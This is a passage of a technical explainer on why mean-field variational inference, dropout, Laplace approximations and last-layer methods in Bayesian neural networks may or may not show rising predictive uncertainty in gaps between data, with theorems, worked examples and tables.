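MFVI needs a longer argument because its input weights are random too. Take two inputs p and q on a line through the origin, with the origin between them, and a third input r on that line that is closer to the origin than either. Theorem 1 is the bound

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)].

It also holds on a line perpendicular to one of the planes x_d = 0, if r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

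To prove it, we split the variance according to the first layer's weights:

Var[f(x)] = E[Var(f(x) | first layer)] + Var(E[f(x) | first layer])

If the first layer is held fixed, only the independent output weights vary, and by the dropout argument the output variance is a convex function of the input. Averaging over first layers keeps it convex, so the first term at r is at most the larger of its values at p and q.

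The second term is a sum over hidden units, each contributing the squared mean of its output weight times the variance of relu(aᵢ(x)). Let t be the position along the line, with t = 0 at the origin. The input to a unit is then ut + v, where u and v are independent Gaussians. The input's variance, Var(u)t² + Var(v), is the same at equal distances on either side of zero, while its mean increases in one direction. For a given input variance, a ReLU's output variance increases with the input mean. So on the side of zero where the mean is higher, the unit's output variance grows with distance from zero and is never less than at the mirror-image point. The unit's variance at r is therefore at most its variance at whichever of p and q is on that side. Summing over the units and adding the convex term gives the bound.

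Unlike convexity, this bound allows a small rise. If the variance is 0.01 at both ends, it can reach 0.02 in the gap, which makes the error band 1.4 times as wide. A mean-field network can therefore meet the strict definition of in-between uncertainty with a much smaller rise than the 34-fold one in the three-weight example.

The bound holds for every choice of means and variances, so a better optimiser or a different prior does not remove it. It also applies to other methods that use independent Gaussians, such as probabilistic backpropagation, which fits them by a different rule. Foong, Burt and colleagues checked this without inference, by training 50-unit networks to reproduce a target variance curve with a hump in the middle. The variance of both the mean-field and dropout networks was too low near the origin and too high away from it, and the dropout curve was almost flat.

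### Where the bounds stop

Neither theorem covers the sine-wave experiment, which used a network with tanh units. The dropout proof works for any activation whose square is convex, but the square of tanh is not convex because it flattens out at large inputs. For tanh, the evidence is the experiment and the general argument that weights need to offset one another.

For a single input variable, Theorem 1 applies only if the gap includes zero. With clusters at −1 and 3, it limits the variance between −1 and 1 but not between 1 and 3. With clusters at 2 and 4, it doesn't limit the variance between them. This last case matters less, because even the exact variance of an infinitely wide ReLU network fell between observations at 2 and 4 in the earlier example. If the data are centred, the theorem covers a gap around their centre.

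With many input variables, the theorem doesn't cover most lines between two clusters, because they neither pass through the origin nor meet a coordinate plane at a right angle. Foong, Burt and colleagues extend the bound to boxes centred on the origin, where the variance at any point is at most the sum of the variances at the corners. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows a very large rise. To test lines the theorem doesn't cover, they placed pairs of clusters at random in five dimensions. Between the clusters, the limiting Gaussian process (GP) had wider error bars than at them, while the one-layer MFVI and dropout networks often had narrower ones.

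Some users of dropout also switch off the network's inputs at random. The variance is then no longer convex, but with one hidden layer, the variance at the origin still cannot exceed its largest value on any set of points that surrounds the origin. At every depth, if there is only one input variable, dropout sometimes removes the whole input, and the network then gives the same prediction everywhere. As a result, if the standard deviation at two inputs is at most s, the average predictions there can differ by at most 2s√(2/ρ), where ρ is the dropout rate. With a dropout rate of 0.05, if the average predictions at two inputs differ by 2, the standard deviation must be at least 0.16 at one of them, however much data there is at both.

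### Four methods on the same two clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues compared MFVI and dropout with HMC and the limiting GP to check that the exact posterior's predictive variance rises between clusters of data. Their problem had two input variables, with clusters centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the line between them passed through the origin. The networks had 50 hidden ReLU units. They drew 250,000 HMC samples after 10,000 warm-up steps.

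HMC and the limiting GP gave much higher uncertainty near the origin, between the clusters, than at the clusters. With MFVI and dropout, uncertainty was no higher between the clusters than at them. All four methods used the same data and noise level. The three Bayesian fits also used the same priors, and dropout's regularisation was set to correspond to them. The missing rise therefore comes from the approximations that MFVI and dropout make.

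The standard deviations also differed greatly in scale. On the square that Foong, Burt and colleagues plotted, which runs from −2 to 2 in both directions, the colour scales for standard deviation end at 10.3 for the GP, 8.55 for HMC, 1.19 for dropout and 0.39 for MFVI. These figures cover the corners of the square as well as the gap, so they do not measure the rise. The GP and HMC values are so high because the prior was broad, with a standard deviation between 10 and 15 at the cluster centres.

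### A second hidden layer makes the rise possible

In a network with one hidden layer, no unit can be active in the middle of a gap and inactive on both sides, because each unit's input is a linear function of x. A unit in a second hidden layer can, because its input is the output of a smaller network, which can have almost any shape.

Theorem 3 of Foong, Burt and colleagues uses this freedom. For any continuous average prediction g(x) and any continuous, non-negative variance h(x) on a bounded region, some mean-field network with two hidden ReLU layers comes as close to both as we like. The same is true of dropout if the inputs are never switched off. The mean-field construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

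1. Make the weights of the first two layers almost certain, so that the second-layer units behave like fixed functions of x.
2. Shape the first unit to follow g(x), shifted up so that it is never negative, and give it an output weight of almost exactly 1. The output bias undoes the shift.
3. Shape the second unit to follow √h(x), and give it an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

The second unit adds nothing to the average prediction, and its contribution to the variance is h(x). If h is near zero at the clusters and large between them, the error bars widen in the gap. For dropout, the construction uses two identical copies of a unit with output weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel on average, but when dropout removes only one copy, the other shifts the prediction.

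When Foong, Burt and colleagues trained two-layer networks directly on a target mean and variance, both families matched the targets, as the theorem predicts. But the theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input, not how predictions at different inputs vary together. In the mean-field construction, every sampled function is approximately g(x) + z√h(x), where z is a single random number shared by all inputs. If the data have two gaps, a function that is above average in one would also be above average in the other, so learning its value in the first gap would nearly determine its value in the second. An exact posterior would rarely imply such a strong dependence.

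### Why training still does not find it

In ordinary use there is no target variance, and the network has to arrive at one by maximising the ELBO. To measure the result, Foong, Burt and colleagues define the overconfidence ratio at an input:

γ(x) = √(Var_GP[f(x)] / Var_q[f(x)])

Var_GP is the variance of the limiting GP, and Var_q is the variance of the approximation. A ratio of 10 means the approximation's error bars are ten times too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means they are too wide. If we replace the GP with the exact posterior of the three-weight network, the ratio for the independent Gaussian is 8.2 in the middle of the gap and 0.82 at the data.

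They computed the ratio at 300 evenly spaced points along the line through the two clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units. HMC's ratio stayed close to 1 with one and two hidden layers, the only depths at which they could run it. MFVI and dropout were often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding layers did not help.

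With a narrower prior, the approximations were still overconfident in the gap, though less so, and they were more underconfident at the data, especially in deep networks. The evidence is stronger for shallow networks than for deep ones, because beyond two hidden layers the only reference is the infinitely wide GP. A network with 50 units per layer may differ more from that limit as it gets deeper, so finite width could explain part of the mismatch.

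Poor optimisation could also explain the missing rise, since training might fail to find a good solution that exists. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested this by starting from a good solution. They drew data from the limiting GP and trained two-layer MFVI and dropout networks for 50,000 steps to copy the GP's mean and variance, so that the networks' predictive variance rose in the gap. The rise disappeared after they replaced this objective with the usual one, 10% at a time, and trained for another 100,000 steps on the usual objective alone.

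Training therefore moved away from a solution it had been given, so the objective is at least partly responsible. The experiment does not rule out another solution with both a rise and a high ELBO, but the form of the ELBO suggests why one would be hard to find. Its fit term depends only on predictions at observed inputs, so the variance in the gap does not affect it directly. The other term penalizes distance from the prior, and this penalty is large for the construction in Theorem 3 because so many weights must be nearly deterministic.

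With one input variable and 50 units in the first hidden layer, the construction needs about 200 nearly fixed parameters below the output. If each parameter's standard deviation is one hundredth of its prior standard deviation, a rough calculation puts the total penalty to the ELBO at over 800. Any good fit needs some precise weights, but a fit that switches off most of its units needs far fewer.

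### The case that depth makes independence harmless

Independence is attractive because it leaves far fewer parameters to learn. A layer that connects 50 units to 50 others has 2,500 weights, so MFVI needs 2,500 variances, while a full covariance matrix has over three million entries to learn. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks do not need correlations between weights, because a complicated function of independent weights can behave like a simple function of correlated ones.

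Farquhar and colleagues start with networks that have no activation functions, where stacking layers multiplies their weight matrices. For example, two entries of the product might be a₁b₁₁ + a₂b₂₁ and a₁b₁₂ + a₂b₂₂. Even if all six weights are independent, these entries are generally correlated because they share a₁ and a₂. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three or more layers, every pair of entries in the product can be correlated. They also show that three layers of independent weights can reproduce the matrix-variate Gaussian, a popular approximation that includes correlations.

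These results concern correlations, but correlations alone do not make the variance rise in a gap. A network without activation functions is linear in x, and the variance of a linear function is convex however its coefficients are correlated. Farquhar and colleagues extend the first result to piecewise-linear activations by considering a region around one input small enough that every sampled network is linear within it. The variance is convex there too. A rise across a gap has to come from bends between such regions, which this result does not describe.

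Their last theorem does cover the gap. It shows that, under some smoothness conditions, a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, whereas Theorem 3 of Foong, Burt and colleagues covers only the mean and variance. But they acknowledge that the solution may need enormous width and very small weight variances, which could give it a very low ELBO, so variational inference may not find it.

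Their evidence that training does find good solutions comes from experiments. In networks with about 1,000 parameters, trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, they used HMC to sample from one mode of the posterior. They fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with correlations and one without, and measured how much worse the second fit was. The extra error was large in shallow networks but fell rapidly with depth and was very small at around four layers. On a small flower-classification dataset, variational inference with a full covariance beat MFVI in networks with one hidden layer, but the two performed equally well in deeper networks.

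In published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, large image classifiers had similar accuracy with and without correlations between their weights. Accuracy was 67.4% with correlations and 66.4% without in one pair of models, 78.6% for both in a second pair, and 80.0% with and 79.1% without in a third. Neither version was consistently better calibrated. Independent weights had the lower calibration error in the first pair, 0.029 against 0.080, but about twice the error of correlated weights in the other two.

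None of these experiments measures predictive variance between groups of observations. An approximation can be close to the posterior in weight space and still fail to represent a combination of weights that matters in a gap. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images is also little evidence of how it behaves on inputs where there were no data. Foong, Burt and colleagues similarly reply that they compare predictions with those of exact inference under the same prior, which the classification benchmarks do not do.

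The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?* (2020), Farquhar, Smith and Gal accept that independent weights are probably too restrictive in small networks, and they again distinguish the claim that a good solution exists from the claim that training will find it. Their evidence supports using MFVI in a large classifier when accuracy is the goal. Foong, Burt and colleagues provide more direct evidence for low-dimensional regression with a gap in the data, where they found that depth did not restore the rise in variance.

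### Too wide where the data are

In the three-weight example, MFVI underestimated the variance in the gap, consistent with its reputation, but its variance at the data was 50% too high. Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression with independent priors of equal variance on the weights, MFVI's predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never less than the exact variance. This result covers the three-weight network, which is a linear regression on relu(x), relu(−x) and a constant.

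They also show that the two errors balance. Any Gaussian posterior has a set of principal directions, which are combinations of weights that vary independently of one another. For each direction, divide the variance under MFVI by the exact variance. The average of these ratios is always 1. The three-weight network has three such directions:

| Change in the weights | Exact variance | MFVI variance | Ratio |
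|---|---|---|---|
| Both slopes up, b down by the same amount | 1.000 | 0.0083 | 0.008 |
| One slope up, the other down | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| Both slopes up, b up twice as far | 0.0033 | 0.0066 | 1.99 |

The change in the first row moves the curve in the gap but not at either observation. The data don't constrain this change, so its exact posterior variance equals its prior variance, but MFVI removes over 99% of it. The change in the last row moves the curve most at the observations, and MFVI makes the variance of this change about twice the correct value.

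Adding weights can make the error at the data much worse. Odgers and colleagues put all the training inputs along a single direction that involved every weight equally. With two weights, MFVI's predictions along that direction were close to exact. With 1,024, they were almost the same as the prior's, although the exact posterior's predictive variance had become small. The data inform one combination of weights, and MFVI spreads that information over 1,024 separate variances, so each barely changes.

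The same thing happened when they fitted a curve with radial basis functions. MFVI matched the exact error bars with 16 functions and gave far wider ones with 1,024, while the exact posterior hardly changed. In a preliminary test on neural networks with two hidden layers, the error bars over the observed region were substantially wider with 512 units per layer than with 16. There was no exact posterior to compare with, so the test shows a trend but not the size of the error. The trend counts against the idea that a bigger network makes MFVI more accurate. They also cite a 2022 result by Coker and coworkers that the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the networks widen.

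People often correct badly scaled error bars by multiplying every variance by a constant, called the temperature. On regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 brought MFVI closest to the exact predictions for inputs similar to the training data, while dissimilar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. In the three-weight network, matching the exact variance takes a temperature of 0.67 at the observations and 67 in the middle of the gap.

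## Methods that keep the dependence between weights: linearised Laplace and last-layer uncertainty

In a shallow network, predictive variance can rise sharply between regions of data only if the distribution over the weights lets them offset one another. Variational inference with a full covariance allows this, but it must learn every entry of the covariance by optimisation. Foong, Li and colleagues suspected that this optimisation caused its poor scores on ordinary regression datasets. Linearised Laplace, which also showed the rise in their sine-wave experiment, trains one network in the usual way and then computes the covariance from a formula.

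### From a trained network to error bars

Training searches for a mode of the posterior, a setting θ* of the weights that no small change would make more probable. With Gaussian priors, this is ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on a mode θ*. The log posterior has zero slope at θ*, so nearby it is roughly a constant minus a quadratic in θ − θ*, and the exponential of this is proportional to a Gaussian density. The covariance of the Gaussian is the inverse of the Hessian of the negative log posterior at θ*.

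To find the curvatures, let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the output changes as that weight changes. With noise variance σ², the curvature matrix of the negative log posterior is

(1/σ²) Σₙ [g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ − (yₙ − f(xₙ)) H(xₙ)] + P

Here H(x) contains the second derivatives of the output, and P is a diagonal matrix with one divided by each weight's prior variance. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out, this matrix is often intractable, and for a neural network it may not be positive definite. Its inverse could then give some combination of weights a negative variance. The usual solution is to drop the term with H, which is small when the network fits the data closely. The rest is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which needs only first derivatives.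 Its inverse is the covariance:

S = [(1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + P]⁻¹

Each observation adds precision only along the direction in weight space that changes the prediction at that input fastest. If the weights have equal prior variances, any direction that doesn't change the predictions at the observed inputs keeps its full prior variance.

The last step replaces the network with its linear approximation at θ*:

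f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ*(x) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

The average prediction is then the trained network's own output, and the predictive variance is

Var[f(x) | D] ≈ g(x)ᵀ S g(x)

Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, also give the version for binary classification, which replaces 1/σ² with p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. For the same gradient, an example that the network classifies with 99% confidence adds about a twenty-fifth as much precision as one at 50%.

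### A kernel from the trained network

The linearised network is a Gaussian process (GP) with kernel

k(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ g(x′)

The kernel gives two inputs a high covariance if the same changes in the weights move both outputs. Putting it into the GP variance formula gives exactly g(x)ᵀ S g(x). If all weights have the same prior variance, the kernel is a multiple of the neural tangent kernel from the theory of wide networks. Unlike the kernel of the limiting GP for wide networks, it depends on the trained weights, so the observed outputs affect the error bars as well as the average prediction.

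Whether the variance rises in a gap depends on the gradients there. Without noise, the variance at r is zero if g(r) is a weighted sum of the gradients at the observed inputs, because the values at those inputs then determine the value at r. Any part of g(r) that no such sum can reproduce contributes its prior variance. The three-weight network from the previous section is linear in its weights, so linearised Laplace gives its exact variance, including the rise.

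A network with one movable bend is a better test, because its output is not linear in its weights:

f(x) = v relu(wx + c) + b

Suppose we observe 0 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The trained weights v = w = 1 and c = b = 0 fit both observations exactly, giving a function that is flat up to 0 and then rises. For simplicity, let the prior on each weight be a Gaussian with variance 1 centred on its trained value. The gradients with respect to (w, c, v, b) are (0, 0, 0, 1) at −1, (1, 1, 1, 1) at 1 and (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) at 0.5. The gradient at 0.5 is not a weighted sum of the gradients at the two observations. The variance is 0.010 at both observations and 0.172 at 0.5, about 17 times as large.

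In the same example, the ReLU unit makes the variance jump from 0.010 just left of 0 to 0.67 just right of it. The unit switches on at 0, so the gradient with respect to c changes abruptly from 0 to 1. In the linear approximation, a small increase in c raises everything right of the bend by the same amount and leaves everything left of it unchanged, whereas in the real network the bend would move left and the curve would stay continuous. The exact posterior includes curves that bend at −0.5, so the low variance on the left is an artefact too. Foong, Li and colleagues saw similar jumps with 50 ReLU units and used smooth tanh units for their Laplace experiments instead.

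Even with smooth units, the linear approximation describes only functions close to one trained solution. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls the Laplace approximation a pragmatic, local estimate because the full posterior may have several modes. If two very different curves across a gap fit the data equally well, linearised Laplace centres its error bars on whichever one training found.

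### The prior sets the height of the rise

Suppose the data contribute precision λᵢ along one direction in weight space and the prior contributes λ. The variance along that direction is 1/(λᵢ + λ), as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) sets out. Predictions at the observed inputs depend mostly on directions with a large λᵢ, where λ hardly matters. In a gap, most of the predictive variance comes from directions with λᵢ near zero, where the weight variance is about 1/λ. Raising the prior variance in the four-weight network from 1 to 4 leaves the predictive variance at the observations at about 0.010, but increases it from 0.17 to 0.67 at the input 0.5, inside the gap.

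Practitioners often choose λ as they would a GP's length scale, by maximising the marginal likelihood, though for a network they can only approximate it. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) instead calibrates the prior so that the error bars from a Laplace approximation grow with distance from the data.

The prior variance of the linearised output also depends on how a network divides a function between its layers. For example, v relu(wx) with v = w = 1 stays the same function if w is multiplied by 10 and v is divided by 10. But with a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the prior variance of the linearised output at x = 1 rises from 2 to about 100. Training to an exact mode under that prior would rule out the unbalanced version, because its weights are much larger overall. But people often apply the method to a network that someone else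 trained with a different penalty or none, and then nothing rules it out. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) lists this dependence on the parameterisation as a weakness of Laplace approximations that can make them unstable.

### Why sampling from the same Gaussian fits badly

Foong, Li and colleagues also drew weights from the Gaussian and ran the original network with each draw, without the linear approximation. On the sine data, the fit was so poor that the error bars filled the whole plot. On ordinary test points from a dataset about yachts, the average log-likelihood of a one-layer network was −3.75 with sampling and −1.01 with linearisation, where higher is better. They were surprised that linearisation did better, because it adds another approximation.

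This can happen in a model with just two weights. Let f(x) = wvx, with standard Gaussian priors on w and v. Suppose we observe 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. The mode is at w = v = 0.995. If we raise w a little and lower v by the same amount, the product barely changes, so the Gaussian gives this direction its full prior variance of 1. But the weights that fit the data lie along the curve wv = 1, and the Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves this curve. At w = 1.995 and v = −0.005, one standard deviation or so from the mode, the prediction at x = 1 is about −0.01.

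| Prediction at x = 1 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian with the linearised model | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian with the original model | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Linearising works here because the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of the linearised model. The Gaussian is therefore that model's exact posterior, but only a rough approximation to the original model's. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* argues more generally that anyone who uses the Gauss–Newton matrix has already implicitly linearised the network, so for consistency the predictions should come from the linearised network too.

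A large network has many more directions like the one in this example, so we should expect sampling to get worse with size. Hauberg's lecture *Bayesian deep learning* (August 2026) shows that Laplace samples work passably for small models and badly for larger ones. Replacing the exact curvature with the Gauss–Newton matrix removes the negative variances but does not improve the samples.

### Cheaper covariances

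Computing the gradients takes one backward pass per observation, but inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. With a million weights, the matrix has a trillion entries and takes up about four terabytes. If there are fewer observations than weights, one can instead use the GP form and invert a matrix with one row per observation, but the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of observations.

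People therefore simplify the covariance, and the simplifications differ greatly in how they affect the predictive variance in a gap between data. The table shows results for several of them on the four-weight network, always with the linearised prediction.

| Covariance | Variance at −1 | Variance at 0.5 | Variance at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0099 | 0.172 | 0.0100 |
| Exact within each layer, none between layers | 0.0098 | 0.136 | 0.0199 |
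| Kronecker-factored | 0.0098 | 0.017 | 0.0297 |
| Diagonal | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 0.0347 |
| Only w and c uncertain | 0 | 0.131 | 0.0100 |
| Only v and b uncertain (last layer) | 0.0098 | 0.005 | 0.0099 |
| Only the two directions that the data inform | 0.0099 | 0.006 | 0.0100 |

The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of the precision matrix, and the variance no longer rises above its value at 1. This agrees with MacKay's observation that his error bars behaved well only with a full covariance. Dropping only the correlations between layers does less harm here, because w and c are in the same layer and can still offset each other. But it doubles the variance at 1, where changes in the first layer can no longer cancel changes in the second.

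Kronecker factoring goes further and approximates each layer's curvature by the product of two small matrices. One is averaged over the layer's inputs, and the other over the sensitivities of the network's output to the layer's units. For a layer that connects 50 units to 50 others, this replaces a matrix of 6.25 million entries with two of 2,500 each. In the example, the approximation removes the rise in predictive variance. The hidden unit is off at −1, so the observation there provides no information about w or c, but averaging the inputs and the sensitivities separately attributes the information from the observation at 1 to both inputs. The result is the same as if the data had constrained w and c individually.

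A single hidden unit is an extreme case. In a regression network with one output and constant noise, the Kronecker form of the output layer's curvature is exact, so a wide network can still get a rise in predictive variance from correlations among its output weights. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025) note in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* that adding a prior precision to a Kronecker product gives a matrix that is no longer a Kronecker product, so they approximate again to separate the factors. Foong, Li and colleagues left combining Kronecker factors with linearisation for future work, since earlier applications to large networks had used sampling.

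Subnetwork methods treat some weights as uncertain and fix the rest at their trained values. Raha and colleagues prove that, in an idealised large-sample setting, any such method underestimates the variance of full linearised Laplace when averaged over inputs like the training data, and that the shortfall shrinks as more weights are treated as uncertain. The inequality also holds at every single input, because fixing some variables in a Gaussian can never make the others more uncertain. The shortfall can be much larger in a gap than at an observed input, where the full variance is already small.

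Whether the rise in variance survives then depends on which weights are kept. Keeping w and c preserves most of it, but keeping any pair that includes b eliminates it. Raha and colleagues propose keeping the weights with the largest average squared gradient over a reference set, such as the training data. In the four-weight network, this rule would select b first, since b affects the prediction everywhere. Their other method, which also accounts for correlations, would start with b too. Keeping only two of four weights is much harsher than their intended use, but their measure of quality averages over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, so it would not show if the rise were lost only in a gap between data.

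Low-rank methods keep only a few directions in weight space, often those with the greatest curvature, which the data inform most. If the remaining directions keep their prior variance, the predictive variance still rises where there are no data, and in the four-weight network the result is exact. The rise disappears if the method fixes those directions at their trained values, because 97% of the variance at 0.5 comes from the two directions that the data do not inform.

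*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* samples from the linearised model without forming the matrix. It adds random noise to the trained weights, then runs gradient descent on the linearised network until the network fits the data again. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect predictions at the observed inputs, so the noise in all other directions stays. Repeating the process gives samples that agree at the data and differ in the gap. This corresponds to assuming that the observations have almost no noise.

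### Uncertainty in the last layer only

According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), most practical Laplace methods treat only the last layer as uncertain. Let φ(x) be the outputs of the last hidden layer, with a constant 1 added for the bias. These are the network's features. If we fix all the earlier weights, the prediction is wᵀφ(x), which is linear in the remaining weights w, so Bayesian linear regression gives their posterior exactly. Ober and Rasmussen call this the neural linear model in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019). With prior variance α on each output weight,

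Var[f(x) | D] = φ(x)ᵀ [I/α + (1/σ²) Σₙ φ(xₙ) φ(xₙ)ᵀ]⁻¹ φ(x)

The matrix has one row per feature, so a network with 50 units in its last hidden layer needs only a 51 × 51 inverse, however many weights the earlier layers have.

The variance is convex in the features, whereas in ordinary linear regression it is convex in x. It therefore cannot rise at a gap input whose features lie on the straight line between those of two observed inputs. In the four-weight network, the features (relu(x), 1) are (0, 1) at −1, (1, 1) at 1 and (0.5, 1) at 0.5. The features at 0.5 are halfway between the other two, and the variance there is half its value at the data.

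The predictive variance can rise in the gap only if the path of the features curves away from that line as x crosses the gap. Many hidden units that bend at different places in the gap can produce this curve, which is why the earlier experiment with 50 ReLU units, fixed input weights and exact regression on the output weights did show a rise.

Standard last-layer regression leaves open how to train the features. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train them together with a Gaussian over the output weights, which keeps all correlations between the weights for a given output. For regression, their objective is the ELBO divided by the number of observations, T:

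(1/T) Σₜ [log N(yₜ | w̄ᵀφₜ, σ²) − φₜᵀ V φₜ / 2σ²] − (1/T) KL

where w̄ and V are the mean and covariance of the output weights. The first term rewards a good average prediction, and the second penalises predictive variance at the observed inputs. For fixed features, the best Gaussian is the exact posterior, so this approach does not have the problem of mean-field inference. The objective needs no sampling, and its cost grows only with the square of the number of features. One can also apply it to a network whose features are already trained, or combine it with a distribution over the earlier weights.

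As in mean-field inference, the ELBO does not depend directly on the variance in a gap, so joint training does not reward features that raise the variance there. Training features by marginal likelihood can also make the posterior far too narrow. Harrison and colleagues expected a similar problem with full training but found that the randomness of small-batch training prevented it. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), which proposes a competing method, argues that a model with uncertainty only in a linear readout cannot forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse.

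### Feature collapse and networks that preserve distance

Feature collapse happens when training maps distant inputs to the same or almost the same features. If φ(r) = φ(p), every method that uses only the features must give r and p the same predictive variance, even with a better posterior over the output weights or a different prior on them. In the four-weight network, all inputs to the left of 0 have features (0, 1), so the predictive variance is the same at −0.5 as at the observation at −1.

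Collapse is partly a side effect of good training. A network that predicts well has often learned to ignore input differences that do not matter for its task, and the training data do not show which differences would matter in regions without data.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass* (2021) proposes to constrain how much the network may change distances:

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖

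The lower bound rules out collapse, since different inputs must have different features. The upper bound keeps the features smooth, which helps the network generalise. A common way to enforce both is to build the network from residual layers, which compute x + h(x), and to limit the weights so that h changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs. If c is below 1, each layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

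Even when features preserve the distances between inputs, a linear readout may not give high variance between clusters of data. For example, the features (x, 1) preserve distances, but regression on them is ordinary linear regression, whose variance is lowest between two equal clusters. The 2021 method, DUE, therefore puts a Gaussian process on top of the features and uses a small set of representative points to reduce computation. A related network, SNGP, approximates the Gaussian process with random cosine functions. With a squared-exponential kernel on the features, variance is high for inputs whose features lie far from those of the data.

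The bounds do not determine how much the variance rises between clusters. In the earlier example, with noise-free observations at −1 and 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at 0 was 0.35. It falls to 0.03 if the features halve all distances and rises to 0.79 if they increase them by half. Both are possible with one residual layer and c = 0.5. With ten such layers, the guaranteed minimum distance is only about a thousandth of the original. For images, it is also unclear whether distance in pixel space is the right distance to preserve. DUE outperformed other single-pass methods at separating photographs of objects from images of house numbers. This supports using it to detect unfamiliar images, but the test did not measure whether variance rises between clusters.

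### How last-layer methods do in a gap

Ober and Rasmussen tested whether it matters how the features are trained. They used ReLU networks with 50 units per layer and gap splits, which hold out the middle third of a dataset along one input dimension. The table gives average test log-likelihoods for two-layer networks on ordinary and gap splits of a naval engine dataset and on gap splits of a building energy-use dataset.

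| Model | Naval, ordinary | Naval, gap | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained network, no last-layer uncertainty | 5.70 | −61 | −6.6 |
| Last-layer regression on that network's features | 6.65 | −42 | −5.9 |
| Features trained by marginal likelihood | 8.58 | −12,295 | −96 |
| The same, with uncertain noise variance | 8.61 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| The same, with the prior tuned separately | 7.96 | −2.3 | −3.9 |

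Adding last-layer uncertainty to an ordinary network helped only a little. Ober and Rasmussen explain that ordinary training does not encourage the network to learn features that are useful for uncertainty away from the data. Training by marginal likelihood gave one of the best scores on ordinary naval splits and by far the worst on the gap splits, although the standard error of that worst score was about 7,500. The models with uncertain noise avoided such a poor score but needed careful tuning, and without it every two-layer model did significantly worse on at least one dataset.

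These scores do not prove that the variance rose in the gap for the better models. On the naval gap splits, the average error was 0.01 to two decimals for all the models trained by marginal likelihood, so the enormous difference in their scores must come from the width of the error bars. Marginal likelihood tends to push a fixed noise variance towards zero, and then even a small error makes the score much worse. Treating the noise as uncertain avoids this and gives the predictions heavier tails everywhere. That could improve a model's score without making the model any less certain about the function in the gap. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) measures uncertainty in the gap more directly, as the ratio of epistemic uncertainty inside the gap to that outside.

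*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) found that standard training makes neural linear models drastically underestimate uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Its method instead trains several output heads on shared features, fitting every head to the data while penalising similarity between them. The features must therefore support different functions that agree at the observations. After training, the method discards the heads and runs Bayesian linear regression on the features, which can now represent functions that differ in the gap.

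The best recent case for last-layer methods is *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, which compares them with linearising the whole network. On a cubic curve with a gap in the data, both methods' error bars widened away from the observations. On nine regression datasets, neither method was consistently better. When GPT-2, a small language model, was fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable at separating correct from incorrect answers, scoring 0.842 for the whole network and 0.823 for the last layer. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours and used 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the whole network.

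The paper also compares the two kernels in theory, for randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the amount of data. Full linearisation fitted better only when there were far more observations than units, and in experiments this advantage disappeared after training. The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty comes more from how a network uses its features than from the features themselves. I think this goes too far for a gap in the data, because the theoretical comparison uses marginal likelihood, and two kernels can explain the same data equally well but differ in the gap, as the last layer and the full four-weight network do.

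Results on the cubic curve depend heavily on the details. Ober and Rasmussen used the same function and noise level, with a gap between −2 and 2. Their last-layer regression on ordinary features seemed to do worse in the gap than a network with no last-layer uncertainty. Hauberg calls the results of restricting uncertainty to the last layer "hit-or-miss".

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the features may be especially poor. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* argues that a network trained almost entirely on failures maps states it has never visited to features close to zero. The last-layer variance φᵀVφ is then also close to zero, whatever the prior on the output weights, so the model is most certain where it has no experience. The paper also reports an exploration task that a last-layer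 method failed to solve, but the features kept changing while the method accumulated its statistics, so their collapse towards zero may not be the only cause.

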